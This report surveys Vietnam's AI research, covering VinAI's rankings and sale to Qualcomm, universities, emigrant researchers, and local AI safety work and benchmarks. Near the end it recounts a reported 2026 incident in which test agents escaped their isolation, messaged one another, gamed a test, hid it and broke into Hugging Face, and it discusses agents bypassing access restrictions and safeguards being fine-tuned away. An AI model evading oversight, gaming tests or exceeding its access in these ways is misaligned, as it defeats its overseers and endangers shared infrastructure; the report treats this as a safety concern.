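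This fits VinAI's own count of eight papers at NeurIPS 2021 and five at ICML 2021, which ranked it 23rd and 25th among companies at the two conferences. If the 4.5 points come from those 13 papers, VinAI received, on average, about a third of the credit for each paper, and its co-authors elsewhere received the rest.

The claim was accurate, but it makes VinAI sound closer to the leaders than it was. The number of papers per company falls steeply after the first few names, and three papers had been enough for 30th place at ICML in 2020. Google had scored 167.3 in Thundermark's 2019 edition, which covered only about 2,200 papers. The ranking also left out work published elsewhere, including PhoBERT, which appeared at a language-processing conference. Publishing 13 papers in a year at these two conferences was still impressive for a company founded in 2019. But the result wasn't a measure of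 Vietnam's AI research as a whole, although Doanh nghiep Hoi nhap treats it as one when it credits VinAI with 90% of the country's recognised output.

### The sale

In November 2024 Vingroup split VinAI into two companies. One of them, MovianAI, took over the generative AI work, and Vingroup owned 65% of that company (Thai, 2025, *Vietnam heavyweight Vingroup sells AI company to Qualcomm*). On 1 April 2025 Qualcomm announced that it had bought MovianAI and that Bui would join Qualcomm. It did not disclose the price. The same day, Vingroup told investors that MovianAI was no longer a subsidiary.

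Vingroup's accounts for the first half of 2025 show a gain of VND1,765 billion (about $67 million) from selling 65% of MovianAI. Bach (2025) reported the gain in September, in *Vingroup earns $67 mln from selling 65% of Movian AI to Qualcomm*. The $67 million figure has since circulated as the price, including in *Qualcomm deepens Vietnam commitment as key global hub* (Hai, 2025). The price would be the gain plus the stake's value in Vingroup's books. If that value was close to Vingroup's share of MovianAI's charter capital, or about VND148 billion, Qualcomm paid Vingroup roughly VND1.9 trillion ($73 million). This rough estimate excludes anything Qualcomm paid for the other 35%.

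Vingroup kept the other company, which is still called VinAI. Before the split, VinAI had also sold products such as a surround-view camera system for an electric car made by VinFast, Vingroup's carmaker, and cameras for housing estates. This business evidently continued, since in 2025 VinAI was advertising an award for DrunkSense, a system that detects drunk drivers. Vingroup also kept VinBigData, the company behind the ViGPT language model, and several robotics and software firms. It had sold another AI company, VinBrain, to NVIDIA at the end of 2024.

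Qualcomm opened an AI research centre around the MovianAI team on 10 June 2025. The World and Vietnam Report's *Qualcomm Launches New AI R&D Center in Vietnam* (2025) says its researchers work in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City as part of Qualcomm's worldwide AI research group. Bui sets the centre's research strategy, and An Mei Chen, a vice president of engineering at Qualcomm, runs its engineering. The centre works mainly on generative AI and AI agents for phones, computers, cars and other devices.

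The centre expanded into chip design in May 2026 (Hoàng, 2026, *Qualcomm officially inaugurates Hanoi R&D Center*). Qualcomm describes it as the company's third-largest of its kind, after those in India and Ireland (TechNode Global, 2026), but Qualcomm has only about 150 engineers in all of Vietnam, according to Index.vn's *Qualcomm expands R&D in Vietnam to chip design*. Chen said that there was talent, but that many candidates had no training for work in a global company and that specialised jobs in AI and chip design were slow to fill.

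The residency survived the sale too. Qualcomm took applications for its own AI Residency Program between 20 April and 15 May 2026.

### What Vietnam gained and lost

Officials and Qualcomm's managers describe the purchase as a gain for Vietnam. At the 2025 launch, where criticism was unlikely, deputy science and technology minister Bui The Duy spoke of knowledge transfer and a better-trained workforce. Thieu Phuong Nam, who runs Qualcomm's business in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, said that Vietnamese talent would now have Qualcomm's scale and expertise behind it.

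The sale can also be seen as the loss of Vietnam's best-known AI laboratory to a foreign company. Anyone who accepts Viettel's argument that countries need to master their own models and training should be uneasy about it. Even To Lam, the general secretary of the Communist Party, who welcomed the investment, used a meeting with Qualcomm on the day of the launch to ask for faster technology transfer, according to The Hanoi Times' *Qualcomm's Hanoi-based AI R&D center is the 3rd largest globally*. His request suggests that he did not assume the transfer would happen unprompted.

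As the optimists expected, Qualcomm has so far kept the researchers in Vietnam and hired more, though it could have moved the team to California. In January 2024 Bui had hoped that young Vietnamese would do "very important work on AI for Vietnam and in Vietnam". The work is still done in Vietnam, but it is less clearly for Vietnam, since it now feeds into Qualcomm's plans for products sold worldwide.

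The sale moved control of the team abroad. Qualcomm now decides what the team works on and what it may publish, and new inventions will most likely go into the US parent company's patent portfolio. But the Vietnamese public never controlled VinAI, which belonged to a private conglomerate that was free to close, redirect or sell it. If the government wants a laboratory that a private owner cannot sell, it will have to pay for one at a public university or a state-owned company such as Viettel.

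BamiBERT, the encoder from July 2026, shows that the team can still release a Vietnamese model under its new owner. Anyone can download it from Qualcomm's page on Hugging Face. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on Movian AI's computers, and by the time they published, three of the four were at Qualcomm in Vietnam and the fourth was at Virginia Tech in the United States. They also released a paper explaining the training, but they do not offer the training text in it. Qualcomm's competitors would gain nothing they want from a small Vietnamese encoder, but they might from a new way to run image generators on a phone. A better test of openness under Qualcomm will be whether the Hanoi team keeps publishing on the subjects that Qualcomm bought it for.

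### The universities

Universities, above all the University of Information Technology (UIT) in Ho Chi Minh City, produce many of the basic resources for Vietnamese language research. UIT specialises in test sets, the collections of labelled examples that developers use to compare models. Five of the eight test sets used to evaluate BamiBERT have UIT in their names. The largest of these five, UIT-VSFC, has over 16,000 student comments. Two of its authors, Kiet Van Nguyen and Ngan Luu-Thuy Nguyen, also worked on the natural language inference test set used for BamiBERT and on CafeBERT, one of GoiBERT's two teacher models.

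Test sets bring less publicity than models, but they suit a university because they need careful human labour and very little computing power. They also stay useful for longer. Developers were still testing new encoders on UIT-VSFC in 2026, eight years after its release, when most models from 2018 were no longer in use.

Phuong Le-Hong of Vietnam National University in Hanoi was one of three researchers who developed viBERT and vELECTRA, two encoders from the same year as PhoBERT. The models' training data was 60 GB of text, three times as much as PhoBERT's, but they were never nearly as popular. Hanoi University of Science and Technology is an important source of young researchers, many of whom soon leave. In August 2025, three students from one laboratory there won full scholarships for doctorates in the United States before they had graduated, which their professor called unprecedented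 (Duong (2025), in *Three Hanoi university students win full PhD scholarships in computer science*).

Vingroup still has some academic AI research of its own, through a research centre at VinUniversity, the private university it founded. VinUniversity's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts more than 1,290 Scopus-indexed papers in six years, over 560 of them in the top quarter of journals, but these cover all subjects, including medicine and business, as well as AI. Vingroup's largest new commitment there is to training. In April 2026 the first 500 people started a programme meant to teach applied AI to 20,000. Nearly all were final-year students or recent graduates, and under 5% had a master's degree or doctorate, according to VinUniversity's *The opening ceremony of the first intake of Vingroup 20,000 Applied AI* (2026). The programme may well supply companies with capable staff, but VinAI's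 residency trained people to do research, taking in about a hundred over several years.

In May 2026 Google opened an applied AI laboratory in Ho Chi Minh City with VNG, Zalo's parent company, and Vietnam National University-Ho Chi Minh City, which includes UIT. Tuoi Tre News' *Google, VNG, Vietnam National University launch Vietnam's first applied AI laboratory* (2026) reports that the first ten teams have nearly 60 researchers from the city's universities and work on subjects including linguistics, healthcare and cybersecurity. They get early access to Google's models and advice from its experts. In return, they have promised to publish at leading conferences and build at least one working prototype. The researchers keep their university posts, so Vietnam does not lose them to a foreign employer, but their projects will depend on models that Google can change or withdraw.

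### Researchers abroad and how to count them

Some of the most successful Vietnamese researchers do not appear in any count of Vietnam's research. Trieu Trinh, who gave the Google DeepMind talk in VinAI's seminar series, was the lead author of the AlphaGeometry paper, published in *Nature* in January 2024. The system combines a language model, which suggests extra points and lines to draw, with a program that deduces what follows from them. It solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two of Trinh's four co-authors, Quoc Le and Thang Luong, also come from Vietnam. All five listed Google DeepMind or New York University as their institution, so the paper is not counted as Vietnamese research.

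Trinh has nevertheless contributed to Vietnamese AI through VietAI, a non-profit organisation that teaches machine learning and holds a yearly conference. In 2022 he and three colleagues released ViT5 there, a model that writes Vietnamese summaries. Kambria's *AI Research in Vietnam* recounts how VinAI explained at a VietAI conference in 2019 why Vietnam needed a research laboratory. Researchers who emigrate can still contribute to the country's AI work, as Trinh has, but they are no substitute for supervisors in Vietnam.

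Some researchers do return to Vietnam. Vietnam National University-Ho Chi Minh City hired 20 scientists through a programme for highly qualified researchers, and 19 of them had doctorates from abroad. Eight joined the University of Technology and four the University of Health Sciences, but none joined UIT, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam welcomes 19 returning PhDs from top global universities*.

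Counting papers by country has become harder since Thundermark's 2022 ranking. NeurIPS (2025) accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, more than NeurIPS and ICML combined had in that ranking. Vietnam had 5 of the ranking's 3,523 points, and to keep that share it would have needed credit equal to about seven and a half papers at NeurIPS 2025 alone. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists the authors' institutions, which could be used to calculate Vietnam's share, but the result would depend heavily on the counting rules. AI World, which mapped the same conference, counts every institution on a paper, including both when one author has two. This favours countries whose researchers often have a second post abroad, while Thundermark's method of dividing the credit does not.

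The sale to Qualcomm also makes it harder to credit research to a country. Three of BamiBERT's four authors work for Qualcomm's Vietnamese subsidiary, so counting by workplace would credit them to Vietnam, while counting by company nationality would credit them to the United States. Both methods would credit the fourth author to the United States, although he did his share of the work in Vietnam. VinAI supplied nine-tenths of Vietnam's points in 2022, so counting by company nationality could erase most of the country's score even if no researchers moved.

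Vietnam's draft AI strategy aims to put the country among the top three in Southeast Asia for AI research and development by 2030, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Building AI capabilities tailored to Vietnam's needs* (2026). By Thundermark's measure, Vietnam had already reached that goal in 2022, when it and Singapore were the only Southeast Asian countries in the world's top 30. The government will have to decide how to measure the country's rank if it wants to track progress.

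## What AI safety means in Vietnam, and who works on it

The Vietnamese word for "safe" (an toàn) is also part of the term for information security (an toàn thông tin), so "an toàn AI" (AI safety) can mean anything from leaked personal data to machines that people can no longer control. A small network in Hanoi uses the term mainly for the risk that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm. Officials and industry bodies talk more about ethics, transparency and human oversight, while companies that build models test whether their models' answers are acceptable.

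### The Hanoi AI Safety Network

The Hanoi AI Safety Network (HAISN) calls current trends in AI development "highly unsafe, posing a real threat of catastrophic risks". It also considers today's safety research inadequate for future risks.

The Hanoi AI Safety Network (HAISN) began as a two-person paper reading group. It then recruited students from Hanoi University of Science and Technology, Vietnam National University and the University of Science and Technology of Hanoi. They met for three to four hours on Sunday afternoons and twice worked through AI Safety Fundamentals, a course from the training organisation BlueDot Impact. In a review of its first year, the network reported 21 graduates and eight hackathon projects, one of which won first place at an AI security hackathon. It also reported three publications, including work that had not yet completed peer review. Four members became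 research fellows at Apart Research, which organises safety hackathons in many countries.

The money came from abroad. Open Philanthropy, a US funder, paid for the introductory course, and a funder called OddlyNormal paid for monthly hackathons. Five members and a group called EA Vietnam also won an Open Philanthropy grant to translate AI safety material into Vietnamese.

The earliest dated posts from the Hanoi AI Safety Network (HAISN) are from 13 September 2024. One advertised a hackathon on the security of AI agents, held on 5–7 October, and the other was about a summit on military AI. The network's first-year review is undated but probably comes from late 2024 or 2025. By then HAISN had funding to continue but needed a new leader, because Hieu Minh Nguyen was leaving for a research fellowship. Another member had won a full scholarship to Waseda University in Japan. VinAI's residency lost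 people in the same way, but it had about a hundred people, while a group as small as HAISN can stop operating when one person leaves.

Organised interest continued in 2026, when AnToàn.AI, also called AI Safety Vietnam, hosted sites in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City for Apart's *Global South AIS Hackathon*. Participants had a weekend to build safety tools or tests, or to do policy research, with free computing credits and a chance to win $1,000. AnToàn.AI may be HAISN's successor, since both ran Hanoi sites for Apart, but neither mentions a connection.

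These numbers are small even for Vietnam, where Vingroup's applied AI course took in 500 people in its first group. HAISN's main achievement was to persuade some technically trained students to take AI safety seriously. One of them wrote that HAISN had made them consider that AI risks "weren't just sci-fi".

### Ethics, transparency and human oversight

Vietnam's software industry association, VINASA, set up an AI ethics committee in December 2024. On 2 December 2025, officials and scientists discussed AI ethics and safety in Hanoi at an event run by VinFuture, a science prize founded by Vingroup's chairman.

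Deputy science and technology minister Bui The Duy summed up the government's approach as "Fast - Safe - Humane", according to VJST's *Vietnam shapes a new AI vision* (2025). Under this approach, AI should support people, who must always make the final decision. Bui named ethics, employment and social trust as challenges. Bui also called open standards, open data and open source code a key to safe and transparent AI, and wanted important applications to run on Vietnamese infrastructure.

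Outsiders can examine an open model for faults, but anyone who downloads it can also fine-tune away its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. This drawback matters more to people worried about catastrophic risk. The benefit of inspection easily outweighs it for a model that gives bad legal advice, but might not for one that could help someone build a biological weapon.

Luu Anh Tuan, who directs VinUniversity's AI research centre, described "trustworthy AI" as accurate, transparent and suited to Vietnamese culture, with someone clearly accountable for it. Luu listed misinformation, biased data and leaks of sensitive information as the risks, and proposed measures that included a whitelist and blacklist of information. In a one-party state with tight media control, a blacklist could block political criticism as easily as false news. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam advances people-centred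 AI development* (2025) reports that Luu also wanted independent agencies to verify and monitor large language models. Independent checks would be useful whichever risks one worries about, because developers have an interest in their own results.

The warnings about catastrophic risk at the event came from foreign guests. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, warned that large models could optimise themselves in ways that make humans lose control of them. Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, argued that the danger was already real because models behave in complex ways that people cannot explain. Bui and Hinton both wanted human oversight, but for different reasons. Bui's rule assumes that a person with the final say can exercise it, which may stop being true for the systems Bengio warned about.

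The National Assembly passed Vietnam's AI law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. A national ethics framework followed on 10 March. It requires organisations and individuals working with AI to prevent harm to people's life, health, dignity, honour and mental well-being. These are all harms to identifiable people, which a regulator can investigate after they happen.

The state press has since moved a little closer to HAISN's concerns. In November 2026, *Phát triển AI an toàn* ("Developing safe AI"), an article in the state news agency's Báo Tin tức và Dân tộc, described controlling the risks as urgent because AI can increasingly operate on its own. It argued that Vietnam should build safe governance as well as adopt AI faster.

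### How model builders measure safety

Developers usually assess safety by scoring models' answers. An early Vietnamese example came from the team behind URA-LLaMA, one of the adaptations that VinAI compared with PhoGPT. Stanford AI Lab's *Crossing Linguistic Horizons* describes how the team tested 13 models on ten kinds of task with 31 measures. Besides accuracy, the team measured toxicity (obscene, threatening, insulting or hateful text), gender and racial bias, and whether typing errors made the models perform worse.

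GPT-4 was the most capable model in every task, but OpenAI's models tended to show more bias. URA-LLaMA and the team's other fine-tuned models were about as safe as GPT-4 on almost all the tests. Some of the original models had lower toxicity scores than their fine-tuned versions. The team suggested that the originals may not have understood the Vietnamese prompts and so gave vague or irrelevant replies. These models are now obsolete, but a model can still get a good safety score by giving useless replies.

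In December 2026, Viettel's VAI-1.3 came first on the Vi-Safety test with a score of 97.99, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (94.30), OpenAI's GPT-OSS (87.58) and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super (81.54). Đại Phú describes the test as measuring whether a model responds suitably and safely to requests in Vietnamese, but doesn't say who made it or how they mark the answers.

All four scores are exactly what a test of 298 prompts would produce if each answer were marked pass or fail, with 292, 281, 261 and 243 passes. Four scores would hardly ever fit the same number by chance, so Vi-Safety probably has 298 prompts or a multiple of that. If it has 298, VAI-1.3 failed six prompts, Qwen3.5 17, GPT-OSS 37 and Nemotron 55. VAI-1.3's lead over Nemotron is too large to be luck, but its lead over Qwen3.5 is only 11 prompts and could depend on who chose the prompts and what they counted as a suitable answer. For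 comparison, Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues (2026) published the 1,954 malicious Thai prompts in *ThaiSafetyBench*, so anyone can check what the test contains. Some of those prompts are harmful in any country, and others depend on Thai culture.

Viettel deserves credit for the improvement over Nemotron because it adapted the base model rather than NVIDIA's finished assistant, so it could not simply inherit that assistant's behaviour.

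"Suitable" can also have a political meaning. VinUniversity's V-Bench benchmark has a category whose Vietnamese name means "digital safety and sovereignty", though VOV's *V-Bench launched to measure AI performance in Vietnamese* (2026) translates it as "safety and responsible AI". According to Giáo dục Việt Nam's *VinUni ra mắt V-Bench* (2026), the category covers national information security, countering misinformation and protecting Vietnam's digital sovereignty. A model could lose points in this category for an answer about a territorial dispute that would be considered neutral elsewhere.

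V-Bench's first ranking also shows why Luu's independent agencies would be useful. *VinUni công bố xếp hạng* (Tuấn Khôi, 2026) reports that Vingroup's V-LLM v1 came first with 68 points, ahead of Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash with 58.8. Vingroup founded the university that runs the test. The ranking's OpenAI models were GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1-mini, neither of them close to OpenAI's best by July 2026. V-Bench's non-profit status and its council of 18 outside and local experts help, but they don't remove the conflict of interest.

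### What a score for answers leaves out

A model can pass every prompt in a test like Vi-Safety and still be unsafe in other ways. It may refuse harmless questions, which doesn't lower its score if all the prompts are harmful. It may comply with a harmful request when a user disguises it or repeats it over a long conversation. It may also contain dangerous knowledge that users can get at once someone fine-tunes away the refusals.

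The largest gap is in testing what agents do. Viettel AI is building a platform on its model for agents that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, starting with a legal assistant. Such an agent might write polite answers and still send a confidential file to the wrong office or bypass an access restriction to finish its task. VAI-1.3 scored 78% on Tau2-Airline, a customer-service test that measures how often a model completes a job. It would take a different test to find out what the model does when it can only complete the job by breaking a rule.

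V-Bench includes agents too, but it awards points for planning, using tools and acting autonomously. Duong Nguyen Vu, the scientific head of the centre behind it, argues in VinUniversity's *To Master AI, We Must First Master How To Evaluate AI* (2026) that whatever a benchmark includes becomes a goal for developers. If he is right, developers who work towards V-Bench will make their agents more independent and their answers more acceptable, but will have little reason to check whether the agents stay within their instructions.

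### Anti-DreamBooth

Some Vietnamese research addresses people's misuse of AI, regardless of how the model itself behaves. The best-known example is VinAI's *Anti-DreamBooth* (2023). DreamBooth is a Google technique for teaching an image generator a new subject from a handful of photos. The user fine-tunes the generator to link the subject with a rare word, and can then ask for that subject in any scene. Photos from someone's social media page are enough to make fake pictures of that person.

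VinAI's defence is a program that people run on their photos before posting them. It changes the pixels too little for most viewers to notice, but in a pattern that spoils the fine-tuning. If *x* is the photo and *δ* the change, the program looks for

the *δ* that maximises error(*θ*\*, *x*), with no pixel changed by more than a set limit

where *θ*\* stands for the generator's parameters after an attacker has fine-tuned it on the altered photo, *x* + *δ*. The error measures how badly that generator reproduces the real person. The difficulty is that *θ*\* depends on *δ*: each time the program changes the photo, the attacker's training would turn out differently. VinAI's more effective version therefore alternates. It trains a stand-in for the attacker's model for a few steps, adjusts the photo to defeat it, trains the stand-in on the adjusted photo, and repeats.

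In VinAI's tests on celebrity photos, generators trained on the altered pictures often produced distorted faces or people who looked like someone else. The protection is weaker if the attacker also has unaltered photos, and most adults already have some online. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) shows that simple steps, such as adding noise to a picture and then enlarging it, can defeat Anti-DreamBooth and two similar tools. Those tests copied artists' styles rather than faces, but the weakness is the same. Attackers can also wait for better methods after a protected photo has been posted. Anti-DreamBooth makes casual abuse harder, but it is not reliable against a determined attacker.

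### Whether Vietnam can affect catastrophic risk

Officials have good reasons to put misinformation, leaks and fake pictures first. These harms already happen in Vietnam, and the government can enforce its laws against the people responsible. A catastrophe would more likely begin with a frontier model trained in the United States or China, where Vietnam has no authority. Since even Viettel depends on NVIDIA for its base model, it may seem pointless for Vietnam to assign its few researchers to preventing one.

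Events in 2026 weaken that argument. Marc Knapper, a former US ambassador to Vietnam, describes several of them in VnExpress' *Việt Nam và cơ hội định hình an toàn AI* (2026) ("Vietnam and the opportunity to shape AI safety"). In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents found a way to message one another, worked out the answers to the test, hid what they had done and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts PhoBERT and BamiBERT. None of them alerted a human. The incident wasn't a catastrophe, but it shows that a failure in an American laboratory can reach infrastructure that Vietnam uses.

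Knapper says that AI, like nuclear technology, poses risks that no country or company can control alone. He thinks Vietnam could help connect governments, particularly as host of the 2027 APEC summit. He is not neutral, since he advises ADEN, a network of former American and British diplomats that links safety researchers with Asian governments and sees Vietnam as a future partner. A summit's host also has more control over the agenda than over what the United States and China agree to.

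Vietnam has more direct influence over the agents it installs in its own ministries. Whoever adapts a model decides how to fine-tune it, which tools it can use and when it must stop for a person's approval. Those decisions limit the damage that a faulty or compromised agent could do in Vietnam, though they won't make a frontier model in California safer. HAISN's graduates and Luu's proposed agencies could work on them together. Viettel's legal assistant would be a sensible first system to test. The testers would need access to it and a few skilled people, but not their own frontier model.
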